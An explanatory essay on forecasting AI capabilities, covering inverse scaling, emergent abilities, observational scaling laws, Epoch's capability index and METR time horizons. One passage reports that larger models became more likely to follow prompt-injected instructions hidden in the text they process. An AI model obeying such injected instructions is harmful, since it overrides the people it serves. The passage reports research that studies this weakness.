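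OpenAI didn't publish a forecast for the headline HumanEval score either, which was 67.0% for GPT-4 and 48.1% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. It also published none for the professional exams that attracted the most attention. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth of test takers and GPT-4 in the top tenth.

### Hindsight neglect and the Inverse Scaling Prize

OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict, and gave the example of a task called hindsight neglect. The model reads about a person who takes a bet and has to say whether taking it was the right decision. In one question, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5. He plays and earns $5. The bet loses $46.70 on average, so the right answer is no, even though David won.

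The prompt begins with ten solved examples, and in all of them the good bets happened to win and the bad ones lost. A model can therefore get every example right by looking only at the result. Accuracy on the question that follows fell with each successive model, through three sizes of GPT-3 and then GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%.

The task came from a contest for examples of inverse scaling, where larger models do worse than smaller ones. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran the contest and describe it in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). They received 99 entries over two rounds and tested them on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, including private models that the entrants could not have tuned their tasks to. They awarded 11 third prizes but no first or second prize, partly because many of the tasks did not show that the failure would matter in real use. People agreed with the intended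 answers at least 98% of the time.

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) then tested whether the downward trends would continue by running all 11 tasks on Google's PaLM with the original prompts. PaLM's largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As size increased, performance still fell on four tasks, fell and then rose on six, and rose throughout on one. Extending the falling curves would have given the wrong direction for seven of the 11 tasks.

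OpenAI's report and results sent privately to McKenzie and colleagues give GPT-4's performance on six of the tasks.

| Task | What the model must do | Trend in PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its result | Worse, then better | 100% |
| Modus tollens | Recognise a valid deduction | Worse, then better | Near perfect |
| Repetitive algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Better | Near perfect |
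| Into the unknown | Pick the fact that adds information | Worse | Good |
| Pattern match suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Worse | Mixed |
| Memo trap | End a famous quotation with a different word | Worse, then slightly better | Below chance |

Even when performance began to improve with model size after getting worse, the problem was not always solved. On several tasks, including memo trap, the largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest, and GPT-4 did worse on memo trap than every version of GPT-3. However, GPT-4 had little difficulty with "into the unknown", a task on which PaLM was still getting worse with size, although GPT-4's training may also have differed in ways unrelated to size.

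Wei, Kim and colleagues suggest that these tasks contain an easier task that distracts from the real one. A small model can do neither, so it guesses. A medium-sized model does the easier task, such as judging the bet by its result, and so gets the real question wrong more often than it would by guessing. A large enough model does the real task. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it directly, but it explains how growing ability can lower a score. On this account, a score below chance may even be encouraging, since the model can already do part of the task.

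The account fits some tasks better than others. McKenzie and colleagues attribute failures on memo trap to a conflict between the prompt and text the model has memorised. Larger models memorise more, and it is hard to predict whether they will also get better at setting that text aside. McKenzie and colleagues thought performance was most likely to keep getting worse on prompt injection, where a model must ignore an instruction hidden in the text it is processing. Models improved on this task up to about 10^21 arithmetic operations of training and then got worse, because they had become better at following instructions, including those they were supposed to ignore. A forecast based only on the improving part of that curve would also have been wrong.

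The trends also depended on the prompt. When Wei, Kim and colleagues included one solved example in the prompt, performance no longer fell steadily with model size on any of the four remaining tasks. When the example also showed its reasoning, PaLM models of all sizes answered almost every modus tollens question correctly.

Later research still finds inverse scaling. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. These make up between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems, depending on the benchmark. The pattern appears within several families of models, including versions of Llama from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The researchers selected these problems because larger models did worse on them, so chance probably accounts for part of the gap. The main finding is that requiring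 short answers reverses the order, which again points to elicitation as a cause. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) extends the idea from larger models to longer reasoning, using tasks designed so that accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer.

### Why loss is easier to predict than success

Loss on a large text is an average over a huge number of tokens, so sudden gains on a few of them hardly change it. Loss also measures partial progress towards a correct answer. If a model raises the probability of a correct one-token answer from 0.1% to 1%, its loss on that token falls by 2.3, but it will still almost always answer wrongly. Loss therefore shows progress at model sizes where a test score stays at zero.

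The same averaging makes loss a poor predictor of performance on any particular task. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, trained two series of models with the same architecture on different mixtures of web text, code, mathematics and other data. The two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning, even when trained with equal computation. Ge and colleagues also found that publicly available models with the same average loss could differ in their scores. OpenAI avoided this problem by training its small models in the same way as GPT-4. A company that changes its data between models loses part of that advantage.

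### Emergent abilities

The best-known case against extrapolation came a year before GPT-4. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Scores stay near chance as models grow, then rise sharply. They collected dozens of examples. In arithmetic, GPT-3's scores jumped at 13 billion parameters, while those of LaMDA, a Google model, jumped only at 68 billion. On MMLU, three families of models scored no better than guessing at around 10 billion parameters and clearly better at 70 to 280 billion.

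One of their examples shows that a model's failure on a test can mislead even its developers. Word in Context tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Given one solved example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size. Its developers suspected a design obstacle, possibly that GPT-3 reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a similarly large model that reads in both directions. PaLM, which also reads from left to right, later scored above chance with about eight times GPT-3's computation, so the obstacle was scale rather than design.

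Wei, Tay and colleagues concluded that tasks no model can do are prime candidates for the next emergent abilities. They named dozens of such tasks, but their definition of emergence can't be used to predict which will come first or when. The size at which an ability appears also varies. With 62 billion parameters, PaLM did better than chance on 14 tasks that GPT-3 and LaMDA had failed with more than twice as many. At first, training models to follow written instructions helped only once they had about 68 billion parameters. Other researchers soon got similar behaviour from a model with 11 billion. OpenAI then used its own methods to train a model with 1.3 billion, which human raters judged better at following instructions than much larger models.

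### The scoring rule

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Many of the tests give credit only for a completely correct answer, so steady improvement on parts of the answer doesn't show in the score until the model gets nearly all of it right.

Suppose an answer ten tokens long scores one point if every token is right and zero otherwise. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the point with probability p^10. The expected score is then 0.6% when p is 60%, 10.7% when p is 80%, and 60% when p is 95%. Raising p from 60% to 80% adds about 10 percentage points to the score, while the smaller increase from 80% to 95% adds about 49.

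A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a true score of 0.6% has a better than even chance of solving none of 100 tasks. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo therefore attribute the jump to small samples as well as scoring rules. Quanta Magazine explains that when they gave credit for each correct digit in an addition problem, the models improved gradually with size.

This is a reason for forecasters to measure accuracy per token and calculate the score from it. OpenAI's use of the logarithm of the pass rate is similar, because the logarithm turns p^10 into 10 times log p. But the calculation magnifies errors in the per-token forecast. If the forecast is 95% per token and the true figure is 93%, the predicted score is 60% and the actual score is 48%.

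Giving partial credit also does not make the model useful any earlier. A ten-digit telephone number with one wrong digit does not reach the right person. If people care about complete answers, the sharp rise in fully correct answers is a real change in what the model can do for them, even when the underlying improvement is gradual.

### Jumps that remain

Wei, Tay and colleagues had considered the scoring rule in their original paper and called it "at best an incomplete explanation" of emergence. They found that loss on six emergent tasks improved even in small models whose scores stayed near chance, which supports the later criticism. But they also found emergence on tests such as MMLU and Word in Context, where the model only chooses between options and so has no long answer that small errors could spoil.

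*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tests the criticism on MMLU and C-Eval, a similar Chinese examination. The researchers scored partly trained models by accuracy and by two continuous measures: the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after the model's loss had fallen below a certain level. A developer who knew that level could use a scaling law to predict when a model would reach it, but finding the level usually requires training a model that gets past it.

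Chance in training can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares small models that learned addition from different random starting points. Their results formed a good cluster and a bad one, rather than spreading around an average. The two clusters also appeared under a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer. If large models behave like this, a developer who trains a frontier model once could get a good or a bad result, and even a perfect forecast of the average would be wrong in both cases.

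A later review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the scoring rule explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous measures and in models' internal workings during training. It leaves open which jumps in behaviour reflect a change in how the model works.

### Why multiple-choice scores stay unpredictable

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which a predictable loss becomes an unpredictable score. They used five families of models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how strongly the result correlated with training computation across the models in a family.

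The researchers first scored each model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer, out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they counted only the answer options offered and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 100%. It fell further when they recorded only whether the model's most probable option was correct. The other benchmarks showed the same pattern.

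Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict mainly because of the wrong options. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives 1% to the right one and 0.5% to the wrong one, with the rest going to other text. The right option has two thirds of their combined probability, so the model passes. A larger model gives 2% to the right option and 3% to the wrong one. The right option's probability has doubled, but its share has fallen to 40%, so the model fails. To predict the score, a forecaster has to predict how much probability the model will give to each wrong option as well as the right one.

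This also revises the earlier explanation, since a smooth scoring rule can remove an artificial jump and still leave the result hard to predict. The Brier score is continuous, but switching to it did little to restore the correlation with computation, because it too depends on the probabilities assigned to the wrong options. However, the models in this study had at most 13 billion parameters, and the researchers think scaling laws for wrong answers may be possible.

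### Fine-tuning small models to reveal an ability early

None of this helps a forecaster when every available model scores at chance. Snell, Wallace and colleagues studied this problem in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024). Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. They found that it makes the jump above chance appear in smaller models, so a model that only guesses when given a few examples in its prompt may do better than chance after fine-tuning.

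The researchers fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data and recorded where performance jumped for each amount. They fitted a curve to how the jump moves as the data shrinks, then extended it to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict where the ability would appear without fine-tuning. They tested the method on four benchmarks where the jump had already been observed: MMLU, school mathematics problems, commonsense questions and judgements of grammar. In some cases, they could predict the jump for models trained with up to four times as much computation as the small ones.

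This prediction reached only four times ahead, compared with a thousand times for OpenAI's. But OpenAI's small models could already solve the problems occasionally, whereas the small models here did no better than guessing. The difference gives a rough idea of how much harder it is to predict when an ability will appear than how it will improve afterwards. The method also needs training examples of the task, which may not exist for an ability that worries people precisely because no model has shown it.

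### Proxy measures

Researchers have more recently looked for proxies, quantities that developers can measure in a weak model and that track success better than average loss does. Ge and colleagues weighted each token in 550 test examples by how much it reveals about a given ability, and used the weighted loss to predict benchmark scores. They fitted the weights on smaller models, drawn from more than 50 public ones, and tested them on larger models from the same series. The mean squared error was around 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about three percentage points.

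*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model predicts each token of an expert's worked answer, given the tokens before it. One of the paper's 80 measures is how often the model's top prediction matches the expert's token, with extra weight on rare tokens. A model that could never find the solution alone may still predict its crucial steps when given the preceding ones.

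They tested this on 18 reasoning models and six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science, programming and professional knowledge. They used four benchmarks to choose a combination of measures, then used that combination to rank the models on the other two. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Ranking by average loss on web text gave 0.36. A single measure chosen in the same way averaged 0.54, and the best single measure in hindsight reached only 0.62, so the improvement depends on combining several.

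In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues used early stages of training to predict accuracy after 18 times as much computation, and their error was about half that of existing methods. Ordinary extrapolation of task scores has a poor record. They cite a 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues in which only a minority of scaling laws for particular tasks extrapolated reliably.

These proxies may provide evidence about a model's abilities even when it scores zero. Two models that both fail all 50 tasks of a benchmark may differ clearly in how well they follow correct solutions, and the better one is probably closer to succeeding. But following a solution is easier than finding one, and nobody knows how much the gap between these abilities will vary on new tasks. The main result also concerns only the order of existing models, so a developer could use it to judge which of two models is stronger,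 but not when either will start to succeed. The method needs correct solutions, which Patel and colleagues took from three strong AI models, mistakes included. For problems that no model can solve, people would have to write the solutions.

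## Forecasting from the results of many existing models

Forecasters who can't train a series of models as OpenAI did can still use the published scores of hundreds of existing ones. If those scores follow a common pattern, forecasters may be able to predict how models will do on harder tasks, or how good later models will be. This is a statistical version of the view that the abilities models already have are a better guide to future performance than the ones they lack.

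The simplest approach relates scores directly to training computation. *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, does this for 36 model sizes whose training computation differs by up to a factor of 100,000. Overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench, a large collection of varied tasks, follow a fairly smooth S-shaped curve as computation grows. In a backtest, which means fitting a forecasting method to earlier data and scoring it on later data, overall scores were moderately predictable.

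But some companies get more ability from the same amount of computation because they have better data or training methods. Many also keep secret how much computation they use.

### Observational scaling laws

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) avoided both problems by estimating a model's ability from its scores on ordinary benchmarks. It used scores from 77 base models, which have had only their initial training on text, in 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way. The eight benchmarks covered knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and the use of several languages.

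Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others, so the eight scores contained much overlapping information. The researchers used principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the weighted combinations of scores that vary most between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models. The second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly programming. Together the three explained about 97%.

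The method treats these three numbers as a model's underlying abilities and uses two equations:

S = θ log C + ν

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β·S + α

Here S stands for the model's three abilities, C is its training computation, and p is the task score the forecaster wants to predict. β·S is a weighted sum of the abilities. The constants θ and ν differ between families and describe how efficiently a developer turns computation into ability, while β and α depend only on the task. Within each family, the first ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of computation.

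The second equation contains neither C nor anything specific to a family, so a forecaster can fit it to models from every company at once, including those such as GPT-4 whose training computation is secret. A single family usually contains three to five models, so few that a steep but smooth curve can look like a sudden jump. With dozens of models from different families, some fall on the steep part and show its shape.

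Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computation than the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of the other 30. Many of the 47 could already do the arithmetic almost perfectly, so for those tasks the researchers lowered the computation limit to a quarter of that and dropped the school mathematics benchmark from the inputs. The predictions were accurate on all four tasks and much better than predictions from computation alone, even though the models used in the fit had often scored only slightly above chance.

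They also predicted how much prompting larger models to reason step by step would improve their performance. For these predictions, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as all 47.

A harder test used AgentBench and AgentBoard, two sets of tasks in which a model has to take many actions in sequence. The researchers held out the top tenth of models on each and predicted their scores from those of weaker models. The predictions were accurate and relied heavily on programming ability. But the top tenth consisted of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other, so the test covered just three predictions.

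### A known model or a new one

Ruan and colleagues used GPT-4's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its results as an agent. They were predicting how a finished model would do on a new task. Predicting how a future model will do is harder because it has no scores yet.

In their best test, the researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 models released since, including Llama 3.1 405B, one of the most capable models then available for anyone to download. The formulas accurately predicted the new models' scores on the emergent tasks. This is good evidence that the relation between ordinary benchmarks and those tasks was real, because the researchers couldn't have adjusted the formulas to fit models that didn't exist yet. But the same limit applies here, because someone still had to run the ordinary benchmarks on each new model first.

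A forecaster who wanted the scores in May would also have had to predict each model's abilities. The first equation can do this for a larger model in an existing family, but for a new family θ and ν are unknown. Any error in the predicted ability carries over into the predicted score. Suppose one unit of ability adds 2 logits on some task, and a forecaster expects next year's model to score 50%. If the model turns out half a unit better than expected, it will score 73%.

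The timing of the September test also favored the method. The researchers stopped collecting new models on 1 September 2024, 11 days before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They acknowledged that they had tried only fairly basic prompting and had not tested letting models use more computation when answering.

### How a capability index works

Forecasting a future model usually means extending a trend over time, and for that it helps to have a single score per model. A capability index estimates this score from results on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Its central equation is

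score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(A − D)))

where A is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The equation comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different exams. AI models are also tested on different benchmarks. The *Rosetta Stone* data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which is only about a fifth of the possible pairs. Two models that share no benchmark can still be compared through a third model that shares benchmarks with each. A computer adjusts all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible.

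The match doesn't determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. For example, adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, an earlier version of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

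| Model's index value | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

A model that scores 39% on WeirdML has an estimated index value of 140 and should score about 25% on ARC-AGI. A later model ten points higher on the index should gain 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, so progress would look more than twice as fast on ARC-AGI as on WeirdML.

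The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Before fitting the equation, Epoch AI rescales scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 40% becomes 20%. Epoch AI also corrects for known errors in the questions and takes each model's best result across settings. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

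Nearly all models score close to zero on the hardest benchmarks, which makes the difficulty of those benchmarks hard to estimate. *Rosetta Stone* describes its difficulty estimates for them as very uncertain and probably too high. A forecaster who relied on these estimates would probably expect models to pass the benchmarks later than they will.

Developers may also train models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would inflate the index. To check, *Rosetta Stone* estimated abilities twice, once from benchmarks that major developers had cited in their announcements and once from benchmarks they hadn't. The first set gave estimates 0.12 units higher, a gap that equals less than three months of progress at the average rate and could easily be due to chance.

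According to its *FAQ*, Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data, so an old model's value can change even if nobody has tested it again. To fairly score an old forecast made in index points, forecasters therefore need to put it on the same scale as the new results.

### When reasoning models arrived

*Rosetta Stone* backtested its trend by fitting a straight line to the frontier models available at the start of September 2024 and extending it for a year. The line slightly underestimated progress. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model, and the data used to fit the line included no models of that kind. The paper chose this date as the worst case for its method, so the small error is encouraging, but this is only one test.

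In an analysis of data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the scores of the best reasoning models had risen by 14 index points a year, against 6 for the best models without reasoning. That difference is easy to miss over a few months, but after two years it comes to 16 points, which on ARC-AGI would separate a model scoring 25% from one scoring about 90%.

Epoch AI also calculated 90% prediction intervals, which should contain the next frontier model's score nine times in ten. For a model without reasoning in September 2024, the interval ran from about 127 to 138. The reasoning model o1-mini scored 136.6, inside the interval, so the first result on the new trend didn't look exceptional. By mid-December the interval ran from 129 to 139, and the full o1 model scored 142.7. The old trend would not have reached that score for more than a year. Epoch AI calculated these intervals using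 models released as late as February 2025, so a forecaster at the time would have had less data and probably a wider interval.

The same analysis extends the current trend to make forecasts that later models can test. It forecasts an index value of 165.3 for a frontier model released on 3 September 2026, with a 90% interval from 162.0 to 170.8, and 170.0 for one released on 1 January 2027, with an interval from 166.2 to 176.4. The intervals allow for errors in the index values and for the scatter of past models around the trend line, but not for another change in training methods that would alter the slope, as happened in 2024.

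### The best score for a given amount of training

Instead of following the frontier over time, one can estimate what developers can achieve with a fixed amount of training computation. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 7,000 checkpoints, or saved versions of models, from 2022 to 2026. Many of these are modified versions of the same base models, and their quality varies a lot. The researchers therefore estimated a boundary that 98% of models stay below, rather than an average. The boundary has the form

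q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where z is the logarithm of the computation used for the base model's initial training, y₀ is the lowest value of the curve, and y₀ + L is the highest. At 10^24 operations, the boundary was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard competition mathematics.

To see whether the boundary lasts, Zhang and colleagues divided models from a public leaderboard into four consecutive periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each period and tested it on the next. The error stayed below 2% on four of the six benchmarks, those testing general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning.

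The error of up to two percentage points is in the share of later models scoring above the boundary, not in the predicted scores. If the boundary is right, 2% of later models should score above it, so an error of that size means that the true share was between zero and 4%. By the same measure, a flat boundary that ignored computation had an average error of 3.6 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the fitted curve. Knowing the computation helped, but much of the accuracy came from the fact that few models score above any high boundary.

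Each test also looked only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of computation already in the earlier data. The results therefore show that the boundary was stable over short periods, but not that it holds for much larger models.

The boundary was least stable in mathematics, where developers kept getting higher scores from the same initial training. In the earliest test, more models exceeded the boundary than the curve had predicted. The same happened to a lesser degree with following instructions. Base models scored furthest below the boundary in these two subjects, so they gained most there from the training developers added afterwards. The formula includes only the initial training, so improvements to the later stages raise scores without changing z. On knowledge tests, base models were already close to the boundary, and it hardly moved.

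Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of training could raise the boundary at every level of computation. Their method would detect this if an unexpectedly large share of new models scored above the curve. This check requires models that already exist, so it can show that a forecast has failed but doesn't help make a better one.

### Abilities that a single score misses

Summarizing a model's ability with a single index value assumes that a model ahead in one subject is equally far ahead in all of them. This is often nearly true. In *Rosetta Stone*, the index explained 71% of the variation in scores on an average benchmark with more than 25 results. The exceptions followed a pattern. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's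 Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern. *Rosetta Stone* cites an analysis of almost the same data by Greg Burnham, who found a second component, which he named "Claudiness", combining strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

An ability profile deals with this by giving each model several scores, such as the three abilities in observational scaling laws. Suppose that success on a software task depends on knowledge and programming in this way:

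ln(p / (1 − p)) = 0.5 × knowledge + 1.5 × programming − 2

A model with 2 for knowledge and 1 for programming should succeed 62% of the time, and one with the values swapped should succeed 82% of the time. A single index would predict the same result for both, since their averages are equal.

Profiles need more data, because the forecaster has to estimate several abilities for each model and several weights for each task. They also depend on the choice of benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent version of the index, uses a larger set of benchmarks but leaves out eight that people find easy. It also adds human results and treats each level of reasoning effort as a separate model. These choices all make its values differ from Epoch AI's. The paper concedes that placing people and AI systems on one axis is open to objection.

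All of these methods are most reliable when a model already exists and the new task resembles tasks that other models have been tested on. Predicting the next few months of progress also works fairly well while developers keep improving models in the same way. A new training method makes predictions of progress unreliable, because the old data only show how fast ability grew under the old method. It affects estimates for existing models less, because once somebody has run a few benchmarks on a reasoning model, the index can place it on the same scale as earlier models and estimate its other scores.

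An ability that nobody has measured is hard to forecast even for an existing model, because there are no results from which to estimate the task's difficulty or the weights in a profile. A forecaster would have to guess them from a description of the task, and the guesses can be badly wrong. For example, ClockBench, which tests clock reading, is not among the index's 59 benchmarks, and a forecaster would probably have assumed, wrongly, that any model good at graduate-level science could do the task. Models that reason at length would also score higher on a general index, but GPT-5 did worse on ClockBench with its reasoning set to high than in its chat version.

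## METR's time horizon: following one ability over time

A capability index puts every model on one scale, but its points mean little outside the index. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, instead measures ability in hours of human work. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's measurements mainly cover software work and include models from GPT-2 in 2019 to the frontier models of late 2026, a period long enough to check several forecasts.

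If a model has a four-hour horizon, the four hours are the amount of human labour it replaces when it succeeds, not necessarily the time it spends working. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that models usually finish much faster than people do.

### How the method works

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) starts with 170 tasks. The 66 shortest take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and one is to pick out the shell script from a list of four files. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

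The researchers then timed skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average. The professionals made more than 800 attempts and worked for 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean (the average on a logarithmic scale) of the times of the successful attempts. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no timings.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, and software marked each attempt as a success or a failure. For each model, the researchers fitted the curve

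p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, and σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The fit gives h, the 50% time horizon, and β, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation has the same form as the one behind the capability index, except that difficulty comes from human working time instead of the models' own scores.

The chance of success is 50% when t equals h. The 80% horizon is h × e^(−1.39/β), because 1.39 is the logit of 80%. If β is 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, and it solves 20% of five-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

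Finally, they fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the 50% horizon against release date. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes. The line implies that the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust this rate more than the horizon of any single model. Tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty, so a set that happens to contain tasks that are easy for their length makes every model's horizon too long. If it lengthens them all by the same factor, the line moves up but its slope stays the same.

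The method also depends on how well the time a task takes humans predicts its difficulty for models. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and found that human time is a good predictor overall, but that the relationship has a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. Frontier models' horizons passed through most of that range as they rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 to about 40 for o1. The kink could therefore distort estimates of how fast models improved in 2023 and 2024.

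To see what had improved, Kwa and colleagues read a sample of failed attempts by GPT-4 and o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, but o1 did so in only 2 of 32. Giving up too early became more common, rising from 8 failures to 16. The samples aren't directly comparable, because o1 could do more of the tasks and its failures came from harder ones, but repeating failed actions had nearly disappeared in under two years.

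### Forecasting a year ahead

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 after another 346 days. The earlier model had a horizon of 60 minutes. The long-run trend, in which the horizon doubles every 207 days, predicts a horizon of 2^(346/207), or about 3.2 hours, for the later model. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR measured about 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The forecast was too low by a factor of almost four. Even the fastest doubling time in the trend's interval, 166 days, predicts only 4.2 hours.

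Kwa and colleagues had seen signs of faster progress. The horizon of o3 was well above the trend line, and a fit to the 2024 models alone gave a doubling time of 143 days. That rate predicts a horizon of 5.4 hours for Opus 4.6, which is still low but just inside the measured interval. A forecaster in 2025 had to decide whether a year of faster progress was a new trend or noise. Relying on a longer record is normally safer, but in this case it produced a less accurate forecast.

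In a January update called Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The estimated doubling time since 2024 was 89 days, which predicts a time horizon of about 15 hours for Opus 4.6. That is much closer to 12 hours, but it was hardly a forecast, because the fit already used most of that year's models.

Only the last few weeks provided a real test of the trends. In January, METR estimated a time horizon of 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025. Starting from that estimate, a doubling time of 89 days predicts 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, and a doubling time of 207 days predicts 6.8 hours. Both predictions fall within the interval for Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, so the result is consistent with either trend.

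The figures are also not strictly comparable, because in March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The 60-minute and 89-day figures predate the correction, and the 12-hour figure came after it. But a 20% reduction is only about a third of a doubling, too little to explain why the 207-day forecast was so low.

*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January update, estimated recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, which can be checked against later models. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base, and could not keep doing so once reinforcement learning made up a large share of their computation.

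### How METR ran out of hard tasks

METR needs both shorter and longer tasks to locate the length at which a model succeeds half the time. But METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less. Once models could solve most of those, METR had to estimate the 50% point from a few very long tasks or by extending the curve beyond the longest ones.

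Suppose a set contains ten eight-hour tasks and nothing longer, and β is 0.86 as before. A model that solves five tasks has a horizon of 8 hours, one that solves six has a horizon of 13 hours, and one that solves eight has a horizon of 40 hours. Two or three lucky successes can therefore raise the measured horizon by about as much as a year of progress would.

The estimates for Opus 4.5 already had this problem. On the original set of tasks, its estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR acknowledged that the true figure could as easily be three and a half hours as six and a half. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon considerably.

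Opus 4.6 had twice the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether this was real acceleration or a statistical artefact. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview followed that spring, METR said only that the model's horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers estimates above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable.

As a model approaches a perfect score on METR's tasks, its estimated time horizon grows without limit, so saturation can make ability appear to surge when it hasn't. An ordinary percentage score would instead level off, even if ability were still rising.

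One safeguard is to leave the highest estimates out of the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, follows METR's rule of omitting models with time horizons above 16 hours when it extends the trend. This removes the least reliable measurements, but a trend fitted in mid-2026 could not show whether progress was speeding up or slowing down with the newest models.

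### The update of November 2026

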